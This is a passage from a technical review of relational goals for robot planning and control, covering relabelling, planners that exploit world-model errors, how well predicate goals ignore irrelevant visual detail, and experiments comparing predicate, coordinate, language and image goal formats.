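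Relabelling lets an agent learn from failed attempts during training. If the agent was supposed to put the cup on the saucer but left it beside the saucer, the program stores the attempt a second time with "cup next to saucer" as its goal, which makes it a successful example of that goal. Relabelling works well with relations because many different final positions provide examples of the same relation. It can't help until the agent moves the cup, since before that every attempt achieves only the relations that held at the start.

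Relabelling also mainly helps agents that learn a policy or an estimate of the remaining effort. A relational world model already learns from failures, because it trains on whatever relations each random action produced. But a planner could use relabelled recordings to learn how many steps remain until a relation becomes true, like the step estimate that worked well in Singh's navigation task. This estimate would guide the planner when it is far from the goal, where the classifier's probability is nearly flat.

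### Plans that fool the model

A planner that maximizes a learned score may find plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Every predicted score contains some error, and the planner keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, which tend to be those whose errors raise their scores. Searching longer gives the planner more chances to find large errors.

High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Suppose the model gives a near-certain "cup on saucer" to only 1% of the plans that fail. If a round contains 300 failing plans, the chance that at least one of them looks like a success is 95%. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If $N$ candidates are about equally good in reality and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen one looks better than it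 is by roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log N},$$

which is $3.4\sigma$ for 300 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000.

The clearest evidence comes from planners that use latent distance to a target image. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the planner's current best plan after every round of search. In a navigation task called Wall, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that an earlier plan had solved. The model's predictions did not distinguish these failures from successes. In all but one of the failures on Wall, the predicted final scene was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

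A relation detector would probably not have helped in these cases, because it would have judged the same realistic but wrong predictions. Jia and colleagues found this pattern in Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They tested how well distance to the goal separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 when measured from the real outcome but only 0.54 when measured from the predicted outcome.

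But the effect is far from universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and in six of them the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In a block-pushing task, Jia and colleagues found that in 17 of 20 failures the model would have ranked a known correct solution above every recorded candidate. The planner had not tried that solution, so a longer search might have helped.

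Jia and colleagues also attribute most failures on Wall to insufficient search, which seems to contradict the other study. Both can be right, because a planner may drop a working plan for a failing one that scores better, and never find another working plan that scores better still.

There is less evidence about planners that pursue relations. The planner in eRDTransformer sometimes chose to move the table or shelf instead of the objects on it. This suggests that the model predicted moving the furniture would achieve the relation, although the robot couldn't move it. Success improved when Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize fixed furniture and excluded that furniture from the search.

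STRIPS-WM is a starker case. Its solver normally treats an action that never occurred in some state as probably impossible there. Without this assumption, the rules for the simulated dinner table still reproduced every recorded transition, but they also allowed 6,864 unrecorded combinations of state and action, compared with 9 with it. Planning success fell to zero. This was partly because the solver now described all the states with just two bit vectors, but success stayed poor even when Ajith and Chamzas forced it to keep 101.

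In the eRDTransformer experiments, however, success rose and fell with prediction accuracy, as one would expect if the planner were not exploiting rare errors. The two failures that Huang and colleagues show for Points2Plans were an unstable placement and a failed grasp. These planners also search over a few parameters per skill, which leaves less room to find errors than searching over a long sequence of hand movements would. An agent that pursued relations by controlling its hand directly would lose this protection. Tian and colleagues' test, which executes the plan after each round, would show how much that matters.

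There are several ways to make planners harder to fool:

- **Check the plan against its own prediction.** Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the robot's total movement from two successive predicted embeddings, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match. On Wall, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time across all their tests. Since the check doesn't depend on the type of goal, it should also work with relations.
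- **Look again and replan.** In Alrasheed and colleagues' manipulation tasks, planning from a new observation after every action, instead of from the model's own predictions, raised success from 23% to 30% when the planner looked five steps ahead, and from 36% to 52% when it looked thirty steps ahead.
- **Prefer plans that tolerate small changes.** *ICPRL* (2026) describes a stability score that averages the predicted chance of success over slightly altered versions of an action. A plan that scores 0.97 only at one exact hand position would then lose to one that scores 0.90 throughout the surrounding area.
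- **Stay close to demonstrated behaviour.** On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues solved 127 by averaging the actions from similar demonstrations without consulting the model. When the model chose among the demonstrations, it solved at most 87.

A relational goal may have a small advantage because the planner can stop as soon as a plan passes a threshold such as 90%, while a planner that minimizes latent distance can nearly always find a slightly lower value. Stopping early would have helped on Wall, but the consistency check worked better there, and the best time to stop differed between tasks.

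Most of these measures address prediction errors. If the detector also misreads real scenes, for example by treating a cup that leans against the saucer as being on it, checking a new camera image would not reveal the mistake.

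## Whether relational goals ignore irrelevant detail

The formula on(cup, saucer) is appealing as a goal because, unlike a photograph, it leaves out the light, the pattern of the tablecloth and the angle of the cup's handle. But a robot given the formula still has to find the cup, move it and recognise when it has finished, and each of these steps may depend on the omitted details.

### The argument and its four premises

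A goal has invariance to a change if the change doesn't alter the verdict on whether the scene satisfies it. With a relational goal, the verdict usually comes from a detector that has only an image to work from. The image depends on the world state $s$ and on other conditions $c$, such as the lighting, the colours of surfaces and the position of the camera:

$$\text{image} = R(s, c), \qquad \text{verdict} = D(R(s, c)).$$

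The argument that a robot with a relational goal will ignore some detail needs four premises:

1. The definition of the predicate does not mention the detail.
2. The detector gives the same verdict whatever the detail is.
3. The agent perceives the scene and controls its arm equally well whatever the detail is.
4. The user does not care about the detail.

If all four hold, the robot succeeds as often after the change as before it, notices when it has succeeded, and leaves a result the user accepts.

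The first premise is true by construction. If a designer defines "on" by the positions and shapes of two objects, the pattern of the tablecloth is not an input, so it can't affect whether the relation holds. This is true for any tablecloth and needs no training data. It is also true for any other part of the world state that the definition doesn't use, such as the angle of the handle. But if a trained network defines the relation, the first premise guarantees no more than the second.

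The second premise can fail while the others hold. A reflection on the glazed saucer might hide the line where the cup touches it. The detector then returns "false" even though the robot has placed the cup as well as ever and the user is satisfied, so the robot picks the cup up and tries again. Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation*, studied such errors by comparing the predicates that a program read from clear videos of people handling objects with those it read from degraded versions. Static spatial predicates were comparatively robust, while those that depend on contact or motion, such as grasping and releasing, were more fragile. Severe occlusion, missing frames and errors in locating objects did more harm than changes in lighting. When another program used the degraded predicates to recognise what people were doing,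 its accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.58.

These results suggest that how "on" is defined affects how reliably it can be detected. "On" is probably among the more robust predicates when it is defined by alignment and height, and among the fragile ones when it requires visible contact.

The clearest evidence that the third premise can fail alone comes from navigation. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained simulated agents to find an object of a given kind, such as a bed, in five houses. An episode counted as a success if the object was in view and within 1.5 m. The simulator checked this itself, so the goal worked like a predicate with a perfect detector, but the agents had only camera images. After training, they started from the same places in versions of each house that differed in one respect:

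| Change in the house | Closest change in the cup scene | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94% |
| Two to eight small objects added | Extra object | 94% |
| New lighting | Lighting | 92% |
| Goal object replaced by another of its kind | Different cup | 86% |
| New walls, floors and ceilings | Tablecloth pattern | 66% |

The means cover eight types of agent. In every row, the goal and the floor plan stayed the same, so the losses came from how the agents used the images. The losses varied widely. One type of agent, which learned from images by trial and error with a method called PPO, fell from 94% to 58% when only the goal object looked different, a change that shifted the colours of the image by about one grey level out of 255. The agent had apparently learned to find one particular bed. The loss from new surfaces ranged from 9 percentage points in one house to 58 in another.

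*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes how unfamiliar objects can also corrupt a world model's predictions, so that an agent planning with the model chooses actions based on scenes that wouldn't occur. A relational goal doesn't protect against these errors.

The fourth premise can also fail alone. A user may want her own cup on the saucer but find a guest's cup there, even though the robot moved the cup without difficulty and the detector correctly reported a cup on a saucer. The failure comes from the same omission that made the goal robust. She could name a particular cup in the goal, but the detector would then have to tell the two cups apart, so their appearance would matter again.

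### Five changes to the cup scene

For on(cup, saucer), the premises give different results for each of five everyday changes:

| Change | Does the definition mention it? | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | No | The detector misses the contact |
| Tablecloth pattern | No | The agent perceives or predicts the scene badly |
| Different cup | Its shape, but not its colour | The old grip fails, or the user wanted the first cup |
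| Extra object | No | It hides the saucer or blocks the arm |
| Moved camera | No | The detector gets an unfamiliar view |

Using a different cup is the hardest case because it can affect all four premises. A wide soup cup may fail the outline rule for "on" even when it stands safely. The cup's shape also determines how the robot has to grip it, however the goal is worded.

An extra object is irrelevant to a partial goal, though not always to a complete goal taken from a photograph. The object may also block the robot's view of the saucer, which is a more practical problem. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a robot that asks a vision-language model whether its current view is good enough to judge a predicate. If it isn't, the model suggests a direction, and the robot moves and tries again, up to a fixed number of viewpoints. The system can also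 ask each question in five phrasings and take a majority vote among the answers.

This remedy suits relational goals particularly well. Whether the cup is on the saucer doesn't depend on where the robot stands, so the robot can move to wherever this is easiest to see. A robot that compares its view with a target image can't move as freely, because a step to the side changes the score even if no object has moved.

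### When the camera moves to the other side

The table above would be different for left(cup, saucer). *Enhancing Interpretability and Interactivity in Robot Manipulation* (2022) defines "left" using the centres $x$ and widths $w$ of two objects along a horizontal axis:

$$x_{\text{cup}} + \frac{w_{\text{cup}}}{2} \;<\; x_{\text{saucer}} - \frac{w_{\text{saucer}}}{2}.$$

Suppose the cup is 8 cm wide with its centre at 20 cm, and the saucer is 14 cm wide with its centre at 40 cm. The cup's right edge is at 24 cm and the saucer's left edge is at 33 cm, so the cup is left of the saucer. If the axis is fixed to the camera and the camera moves to the opposite side of the table, both coordinates change sign. The cup's centre is then at −20 cm and the saucer's at −40 cm, so the cup counts as right of the saucer, although neither has moved.

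The reversal happens in two steps as the camera circles the table. When the camera has moved through an angle $\theta$, the distance between the centres along its horizontal axis is $20\cos\theta$ cm, and "left" requires more than 11 cm, half the sum of the widths. The cup therefore counts as left of the saucer up to about 57 degrees, as neither left nor right between 57 and 123 degrees, and as right after that. Small camera movements don't change the relation unless the objects are close to the threshold.

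The first premise fails for "left" when the camera moves, because the definition of "left" depends on the viewpoint. Four of the seven relations in the planner by Huang, Conkey and Hermans are of this kind. *SATURN* (2026), which deals with spatial questions across several viewpoints, attaches each directional relation to an explicit anchor, which can be a camera, an object or an imagined viewer. The 2022 system instead measures all coordinates from the robot's base. Moving the camera then makes no difference, provided the program has the camera's position, but a user who sits facing the robot has to remember that "left" means the robot's left.

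"On" needs no such convention, because whether one object touches or contains another is the same from every side, and gravity determines which one is underneath. *Commonsense Spatial Reasoning for Visually Intelligent Agents* (2021) similarly distinguishes spatial words that depend on the observer's viewpoint from topological relations, which stay the same under any stretching or bending of space that keeps neighbouring points together.

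Even when the axes are fixed, different objects may be visible from different cameras. The dataset *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) has scene graphs for a fixed camera and for one on the robot's wrist. The relations in both graphs come from the same world coordinates, but the wrist camera's graph contains only the objects visible from the wrist. Changing the view can therefore remove the saucer from the graph without reversing any relation.

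Relational goals have a modest advantage when the program is wrong about the camera's angle. If the camera gets turned by 5 degrees and the program doesn't correct for it, an object one metre away appears about 9 cm from its true position. But the cup and the saucer shift together, so the offset between them is wrong by less than 2 cm. A goal that specified only the cup's coordinates would be off by the full 9 cm.

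### Graphs and images under changed appearance

Several experiments compare graphs or object representations with raw images in scenes that look different from the training scenes. Most of them don't isolate the effect of the goal format, because something other than the goal differs between the two conditions.

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) uses videos of people to learn what a finished task looks like. *Vision-based Manipulation from Single Human Video with Open-World Object Graphs* (2024) presents ORION, a system that extracts a series of object graphs from one video and uses them as a plan. *Compose by Focus* (Qi, Chen and Yang, 2025) and *SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) keep the goal in language and change what the robot observes. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) uses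 a target image and splits both that image and the current view into objects.

| Study | Goal | Agent's observation | Isolates the goal format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Object boxes and distances | Camera images in the robot tasks | Yes |
| ORION | Object graphs | Object graphs | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Language | Scene graph | No |
| Mattes and colleagues | Language | Scene graph | No |
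| Nazirjonov and colleagues | Picture split into objects | Picture split into objects | No |

Kumar and colleagues' method, GraphIRL, draws a box around each object in a video frame and records the boxes and the distances between their centres. A network turns these numbers into an embedding, and the robot's reward rises as the embedding of the current scene gets closer to one made from the final frames of the videos. XIRL, the main method it was compared with, learns the same way but from whole images. Training differed between the methods only in the reward.

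The videos showed people with various objects, and the robot's simulated world looked nothing like the videos. In simulation, the robot learned to reach a marked spot in 100% of trials with the graph reward and 48% with the image reward. It pushed a cube to a goal position in 83% of trials with the graph reward and 19% with the image reward. On a real arm, with 15 trials per task, the success rates with the graph and image rewards were 86% and 26% for reaching, 60% and 27% for pushing, and 53% and 6% for putting a peg into a box.

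This is strong evidence that a goal based on object positions can still work after a change of appearance that makes an image-based goal fail. However, during training, the boxes for the current scene came from the simulator's record of object positions, so the graph reward had a nearly perfect detector and the second premise was barely tested. The goal also recorded positions and distances in the image rather than true-or-false relations such as "on". These measurements change when the camera moves, so the goal lacks the invariance that "on" has by definition.

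The 2025 thesis *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* lists four kinds of variation that ORION is meant to handle: the background, the camera position, the layout, and new objects of the same category. Three of these match the changes considered here. But ORION uses graphs for both the goal and the current scene, so its robustness doesn't show how much the goal contributes. Its graphs also guide the paths along which the robot moves objects, which a list of final relations would not specify.

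Qi and colleagues tested how well skills learned in simple scenes transfer to crowded ones. Their robot learned each skill separately, such as putting one vegetable into a basket. In the test, it had to carry out several skills in a scene that contained all the objects, sometimes against a new background. For each step, one program finds the objects named in the instruction and another model labels the relations between them, so the graph contains only what matters for that step. Averaged over five simulated tasks, the results were:

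| What the policy observes | Single skills | Combined skills | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (Diffusion Policy) | 100% | 21% | 79 |
| 3D points (DP3) | 96% | 28% | 69 |
| Images, with large-scale pretraining (π0) | 78% | 30% | 48 |
| Scene graph | 97% | 86% | 11 |

The scores are the percentage of skills completed. The combined tasks changed the appearance of the scene and also required the robot to complete several steps. A real-world test was closer to just adding extra objects. After learning on a clean table, the robot had to pick up one vegetable in a cluttered scene. The scene-graph policy scored 100%, but so did π0, which used images and no graph. The other two policies scored 60% and 70%. When the robot had to pick up all the vegetables in turn, the scene-graph policy scored 97% and π0 only 5%, which suggests that π0's low score was not due to clutter alone.

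Mattes and colleagues changed only the number of objects. They added three to nine unfamiliar ones to simulated kitchens and compared success over 24 tasks:

| What the policy observes | Normal scene | With extra objects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 14.8% | 11.5% | 3.3 |
| Graph of all objects | 17.0% | 16.3% | 0.7 |
| Graph of a fixed number of selected objects | 18.4% | 15.5% | 2.9 |
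| Graph selected with task guidance (SIR) | 19.5% | 19.2% | 0.3 |

On average, the image policy lost about a fifth of its successes, and SIR lost almost none. The graph version that selected a fixed number of objects without guidance lost nearly as much as the image policy, so using a graph was not sufficient. An extra object may have taken the place of one that the robot needed. On tasks with doors, SIR and the image policy both lost about 7 points.

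Surprisingly, SIR's robustness in some tasks came from ignoring even relevant objects. For closing a single door, the learned graph almost always contained the robot and its gripper but left out the cabinet and the microwave whose doors the robot was supposed to close. SIR still did better than a version that included them. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the robot could succeed with a fixed movement because the training scenes were so alike. Such a policy is unaffected by distractors, but it also fails to respond to changes that matter. A test of invariance therefore needs a companion test in which something relevant changes, such as the position of the door.

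The graphs in these comparisons used the simulator's exact object outlines. In the supplement to *SIR*, when a trained network had to find the objects in normal scenes, two versions of the graph with all objects fell from 16.7% to 12.3% and from 15.9% to 12.5%, below the image policy's 14.8%. These drops are at least as large as the one that extra objects caused the image policy. Training on the imperfect outlines might reduce the loss, since these policies had learned only from exact ones.

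### Image embeddings without predicates

The experiments so far have mostly compared graphs with image encoders trained on limited data. With better training, an image embedding could in principle become as insensitive to lighting and patterns as a graph is, and a robot given a target image could then disregard them without using predicates.

Nazirjonov and colleagues' results support this view. Their model represents each object with its own embedding, called a slot. They compared it with two world models that embed the scene as a whole, DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained encoder, and LeWorldModel, which learns its own. In a task with a T-shaped block, the slot model kept the highest success rates when objects changed colour, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, the slot model and DINO-WM both stayed close to their normal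 success rates under every change, including new lighting and a camera turned by 5 degrees. LeWorldModel's success rate fell almost to that of a random policy, 48%, when the camera turned or the background changed colour.

Since the slot model builds on the same family of pretrained features as DINO-WM, Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to those features. Dividing the scene into objects added less. A new background colour in the block task was difficult for all the models, and they all failed when an object changed shape, because a differently shaped block moves differently when pushed. A relational goal would not solve the shape problem, which concerns the third premise.

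Pretrained features are not always enough, however. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, changed the background in a maze task and found that DINO-WM lost between 10% and 40% of its successes. They noticed that the largest source of variation in its features was mostly the background and layout. Their remedy is a small additional encoder that brings two scenes together if they develop alike. For the new embeddings $w$ and $w'$ of two scenes, training aims for

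$$\lVert w - w' \rVert \approx \gamma\, \lVert T(w, a) - T(w', a') \rVert,$$

where $T$ predicts the next embedding after the actions $a$ and $a'$, and $\gamma$ is a number below one. A checked background and a plain one make no difference to how a ball rolls, so the two scenes should end up with similar embeddings. Giving every scene the same embedding would also satisfy the equation, and an extra term in the training prevents this by keeping the embeddings spread out.

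| Model | Success, normal background | Average loss over five visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% |
| With the additional encoder | 78% | None (3.1% gain) |

These losses are relative to each model's own success rate. Each rate comes from 50 trials, so the small gain is probably noise. In the block-pushing task with little training data, DINO-WM lost 48% of its successes and the new model lost 8%. The new model succeeded less often than DINO-WM under normal conditions (36% against 48%), but more often on average after the changes (about 33% against 25%).

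The row with varied backgrounds shows how learned invariance differs from the first premise. The model in that row lost nothing under two of the background changes but 22% under a strong colour gradient outside its training range. A designer can tell from the definition of "on" that the background never matters, but has to measure an embedding's invariance again for each new kind of change. However, a relational goal also needs a detector, whose invariance is learned too. If the detector uses the same pretrained features as the image planner, both may fail on the same backgrounds.

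*stable-worldmodel* (2026), a common test platform, found that even mild visual changes sharply reduced planning success for most image-based planners. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) adapts the world model during use instead of training it beforehand to ignore visual changes. Its tests include darker images and changed colours.

A goal can also omit detail without using predicates. *RT-Sketch* (2024) compares robots that receive a hand-drawn sketch, a goal image or a sentence. They performed similarly in straightforward scenes, but the robots given sketches were more robust when there were distracting objects. Somebody who sketches a cup on a saucer is unlikely to draw the pattern of the tablecloth. The sketch still shows roughly where things go, which the predicate on(cup, saucer) does not.

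These tests may not capture a further difficulty with target images, which is that the goal image and the current view can differ in lighting throughout the task. For example, a user might take the photograph in the morning and run the robot in the evening. If an experimenter changes the goal image along with the scene, the test covers only how the model responds to an unfamiliar appearance. Toso and colleagues describe their changes as applied at test time, which leaves open whether the goal images also had the new backgrounds.

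Kumar and colleagues' experiment shows such a mismatch more clearly, since the goal came from videos of people and the current view from a robot's world. The image-based rewards stayed low even when the robot had succeeded, because the embedding of the finished scene was still far from the goal's. Their image encoder was a small network that predated current pretrained features, so the result may overstate the problem for a modern planner.

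Even a perfectly trained embedding of this kind would not ignore the same details as a relational goal. Toso and colleagues' encoder discards whatever doesn't affect how the scene develops. The goal on(cup, saucer) leaves open the angle of the cup's handle and the position of the saucer, but both affect how the scene develops, so the encoder should keep them.

The opposite error, ignoring a detail that matters, is also possible. Suppose two cups differ only in colour and the photograph shows the red one on the saucer and the blue one on the table. Swapping the cups would not change how the scene responds to a push, so the training would tend to give both arrangements similar embeddings, and the planner might accept the blue cup on the saucer. A relational goal can name the red cup, but the detector then has to be sensitive to the cup's colour and not to the tablecloth's. Which colours matter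 depends on what the user wants, and a model can't learn that from how objects move.

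## Agents trained on relational, coordinate and image goals

A robot's success depends on its cameras, its training and how it chooses movements, as well as on its goal format, and most of the comparisons so far changed several of these at once. A few experiments vary the goal format and keep the rest of the agent nearly the same. Their agents learn a policy, a network that picks each movement directly from the current situation and the goal, whereas the planners described earlier search through predicted futures.

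### Five formats for one simulated arm

Hamm (2026), in the master's thesis *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, gave a simulated robot arm its goal in five formats. The arm works at a table with a drawer unit, a small block that it can grasp and a large cylinder that it can only push. The formats are:

- the pixels of a picture of the finished scene
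- an embedding of that picture from CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar embeddings
- CLIP's embedding of a sentence that describes where the objects are
- a vector of 9 or 12 bits, one for each predicate
- a coarse position grid, which marks the cells that contain the block, the cylinder and the drawer handle

Nine of the predicates describe where the block is (on the drawer unit, in the drawer or on the table), whether the drawer is open or closed, and which quarter of the table the cylinder is in, all with the objects at rest. They distinguish only $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ arrangements. The other three describe contact, such as the gripper holding the block. A goal vector gives a value for every predicate, so even when the task is just to close the drawer, it also specifies where the block and the cylinder should be.

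Apart from the agent that works from pixels, all the agents learn in the same way:

1. A scripted program records the arm performing one skill at a time, such as moving the drawer or pushing the cylinder.
2. One network turns the current view $s$ and a movement $a$ into a short vector $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns the goal $g$ into a vector $\psi(g)$. The movement's score is the product $\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g)$.
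3. Training raises the score when the goal matches a situation that occurs later in the same recording, and lowers it for situations from other recordings. The score therefore reflects how likely the movement is to lead to the goal, and nobody has to design a reward.
4. The policy learns to choose movements with high scores.

Hamm first trained 48 versions of the controller with image embeddings as goals and kept the two best. Starting from these two, Hamm then continued training for each of the other goal formats, keeping the network for views and movements fixed. The pixel-based agent is a separate policy with its own image network, based on an earlier method.

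### Success on whole tasks

In the following results, each agent received the finished arrangement as a single goal:

| Task | Raw image | Picture embedding | Sentence | Predicates | Position grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 100% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Put the block on the drawer unit | 60% | 45% | 38% | 8% | 20% |
| Take the block from the drawer, put it on top, close the drawer | 100% | 35% | 35% | 0% | 15% |
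| Push the cylinder, then open the drawer | 60% | 95% | 43% | 15% | 10% |
| Close the drawer, then push the cylinder | 60% | 90% | 68% | 72% | 50% |
| Mean | 76% | 73% | 49% | 35% | 37% |

The predicate vector did better than the sentence on both tasks that begin with closing the drawer, but with it the arm almost never placed the block correctly. The two kinds of picture had similar averages but very different results on individual tasks. The raw-image agent always took the block out, put it on top and closed the drawer, while the agent given the picture embedding succeeded in only 35% of trials. Because the two agents have different image networks, this difference is weak evidence about goal formats.

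These percentages are rough because each agent had ten trials per task and training was unstable. For the two controllers with picture embeddings, success on a task changed by about 15 percentage points on average from one saved version to the next. Hamm reports the best version of each agent, chosen by its success on these same five tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

The position grid isn't a fair test of coordinates in general, because a goal in this format can specify only an approximate region. The grid divides the block's height into layers of about 7 cm, while the simulator requires the block to be within 1 cm of the right height.

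### Encoding against information

*Dual Goal Representations* (2025), a paper on learned goal formats, requires that a format contain enough information to choose the best actions and leave out whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. By this standard the sentence and the predicate vector are equal, because Hamm's program generated both from the same list of true predicates. Neither specifies where on the drawer unit the block should go, for example, so vagueness can't explain why the sentence led to success in 38% of those trials and the vector in 8%. The gap must come from the encoding or from how the controller learned to use it.

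Hamm's explanation is that CLIP's embedding works better when a goal combines several facts. To test this, Hamm also gave the agents the tasks in smaller pieces, as a planner would. A program set one goal at a time and moved to the next when the predicates showed that the arm had reached it. In a further test, the arm attempted each piece separately, from a correct starting position.

| What the agent received | Picture embedding | Sentence | Predicates |
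|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task as one goal | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| One goal per skill, in sequence | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| Two goals per skill, in sequence | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| A single skill, separately | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| Half a skill, separately | 81% | 86% | 82% |

As Hamm points out, the predicate vector performed nearly as well as the sentence on separate skills. But the gap was no larger when the arm had to perform the skills in sequence. Only the whole-task goals produced a large gap, of 14 points. This partly fits the explanation, since a whole-task goal often requires several changes together. However, placing the block on the drawer unit changes only one fact, and the gap there was 30 points.

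The training procedure may have contributed to the gap in two ways. The goal network had already been trained on CLIP's picture embeddings, and a sentence embedding has the same length and comes from the same system. Before any training on sentences, the two controllers completed 25% and 34% of trials when given a sentence embedding. A vector of 9 or 12 bits doesn't fit the same input layer, so at least that layer had to be trained from scratch. Hamm also trained with six wordings of the sentences and reports the best result among them. A bit vector has no wording to vary, and having more versions to choose from is an advantage when results are this unstable.

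Keeping one network fixed makes the comparison cleaner but favours goals that resemble the original pictures. When Hamm trained one controller on sentences from the start, with nothing fixed, its success rose from 45% to 56% on whole tasks and from 81% to 100% on separate skills. The predicate vector, which had more room to improve, was not tested this way.

*GIFT* (2026) gives an extreme example of a mismatch between goal and training. It fine-tunes a robot policy with goal images after the policy has learned to follow written instructions. When the policy was given only the goal images, its success at grasping and stacking fell to zero. This shows how much the policy relied on written instructions. It isn't evidence that images make bad goals, since they were useful in combination with the instructions.

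CLIP's ability to relate words to pictures was probably not the main reason the sentences worked better. On images from the simulator, CLIP matched pictures to their descriptions barely better than chance. Hamm raised its accuracy from 1–2% to 14% with further training, but the success rate of the best sentence-based agent fell from 58% to 42%. The policy may have used the sentence embedding mostly as a distinctive code for each arrangement.

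How a goal is encoded can matter even when it doesn't involve images. Hu and Horii (2026), in *SADP*, trained policies that are always given the current step of a task. Over six simulated tasks, the average success rate was 79% when the step was given as text and 64% when it was given only as a number. The largest drop, from 75% to 42%, came in a task that repeats the same push several times. The text can describe each push in the same words, so what the policy learns about one push helps with the others, whereas the step numbers have unrelated codes. A predicate vector avoids this problem because two goals that share a fact also share the bit that represents it.

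### Five runs with two verdicts

With one goal per skill, the best sentence-based agent succeeded in 29 of 50 trials. Hamm watched all 21 failures. In four, the arm pushed the cylinder when it should have handled the block. Five others were not clearly failures. In those trials, the task was to push the cylinder into a certain quarter of the table and then open the drawer. According to the predicates, the arm had done both, so the program ended the trial, but the simulator's geometric check rejected the result.

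The likely cause is that the predicate for the cylinder doesn't require it to be within a set distance of a target point. The predicate assigns the cylinder to the nearest of four centres, which are 12 cm apart in one direction and 18 cm in the other. A cylinder near the point where the quarters meet is almost 11 cm from its assigned centre, while the geometric check allows at most 8 cm. Since the program gives the next goal as soon as the predicate becomes true, the arm may leave the cylinder just inside the target quarter.

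Counting the five trials as successes raises the agent's result on this task from 1 in 10 to 6 in 10, and its overall success rate from 58% to 68%. They should count if the user wanted the cylinder anywhere in that quarter rather than at a particular spot. The correction doesn't affect the whole-task results in the first table, because the discrepancy appeared only when the agent received its goals in pieces.

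### Predicates against exact coordinates

The older comparison, by Akakzia and colleagues, is between relational and coordinate goals, with no images. Both agents received the positions of the three blocks from the simulator. One agent's goals were configurations of the nine "close" and "above" predicates. For the other, a program turned each configuration into a coordinate goal by drawing random block positions that satisfied it.

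The coordinate agent learned faster, reaching a success rate of 95% after 708,000 practice episodes, while the predicate agent needed 1,238,000. But the agents' rewards also differed. The coordinate agent earned a point for every block within 5 cm of its target, whereas the predicate agent earned nothing until all nine values were right. Partial credit for individual blocks probably helped the coordinate agent, but Akakzia and colleagues attribute its faster learning to relabelling, which gave more frequent learning signals with coordinate goals than with predicates.

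The two success rates also measure different things because each agent had a different kind of goal. Blocks are 5 cm wide, so the coordinate agent could bring every block within 5 cm of its target and still miss the configuration that the coordinates came from. A 95% success rate on coordinates may therefore correspond to a lower success rate on relations.

The predicate agent also needed a lot of help to learn. About a third of its training scenes started with a stack already built, and half started with a block already in the gripper. The agent performed significantly worse when Akakzia and colleagues removed any of three things: these prepared scenes, its schedule for choosing practice goals, or the network structure that lets it apply what it learns about one pair of blocks to the others.

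### The easiest valid arrangement

Once trained, the predicate agent on average moved the blocks 26 cm less in total than the coordinate agent did for the same configurations and finished 13 steps sooner. If the red block has to be close to the green one, an agent with a relational goal can push the red block over and leave the green one where it is. An agent with a coordinate goal may have to carry both blocks across the table to positions that don't matter for the task.

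Relational goals let the agent choose the easiest valid arrangement, but the experiment probably overstates this benefit. The program drew the coordinates at random, regardless of where the blocks already were. A person who wanted a cup on a saucer would usually specify the saucer's current position. A program could similarly look for the valid coordinates that need the least movement, but it would have to know the relation, and it might misjudge which arrangement is easiest for the arm, which the predicate agent learns from practice.

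The saving also helps only if the user has no preference among the valid arrangements. An agent that is free to choose will choose one that is easy to reach. For example, it might leave a saucer at the edge of the table because the saucer started there.

### From instructions to goals

Akakzia and colleagues then tested how well each kind of goal links language to movement. They trained their network, which generates goals from a starting configuration and an instruction, on 5,000 examples, once with predicates and once with coordinates. They measured precision, the share of generated goals that satisfy the instruction, and recall, the share of all valid configurations that the network finds in 100 attempts.

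| Starting configuration and instruction | Predicates: precision | Predicates: recall | Coordinates: precision | Coordinates: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination seen in training | 97% | 93% | 66% | 5% |
| Both seen, but not together | 93% | 94% | 78% | 2% |
| New starting configuration | 98% | 95% | 39% | 6% |
| New instruction | 99% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Both new | 98% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

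The predicate version found nearly all the valid results, although the training examples contained only about a fifth of them. Combined with the trained policy, it carried out 89% of instructions on the first attempt. Because it could generate a different goal after a failure, the rate rose to 99% within five attempts. For logical combinations of instructions, the rates were 74% and 94%.

Another agent learned to act on the sentences without an intermediate goal configuration. It carried out 76% of the instructions, and further attempts did not raise this figure because it could always move blocks together or apart but never stack them. Even for instructions it could follow, it produced about 4 different configurations in 50 repetitions, compared with 17 for the predicate agent. The predicate agent's variety therefore probably did not come from the instructions alone.

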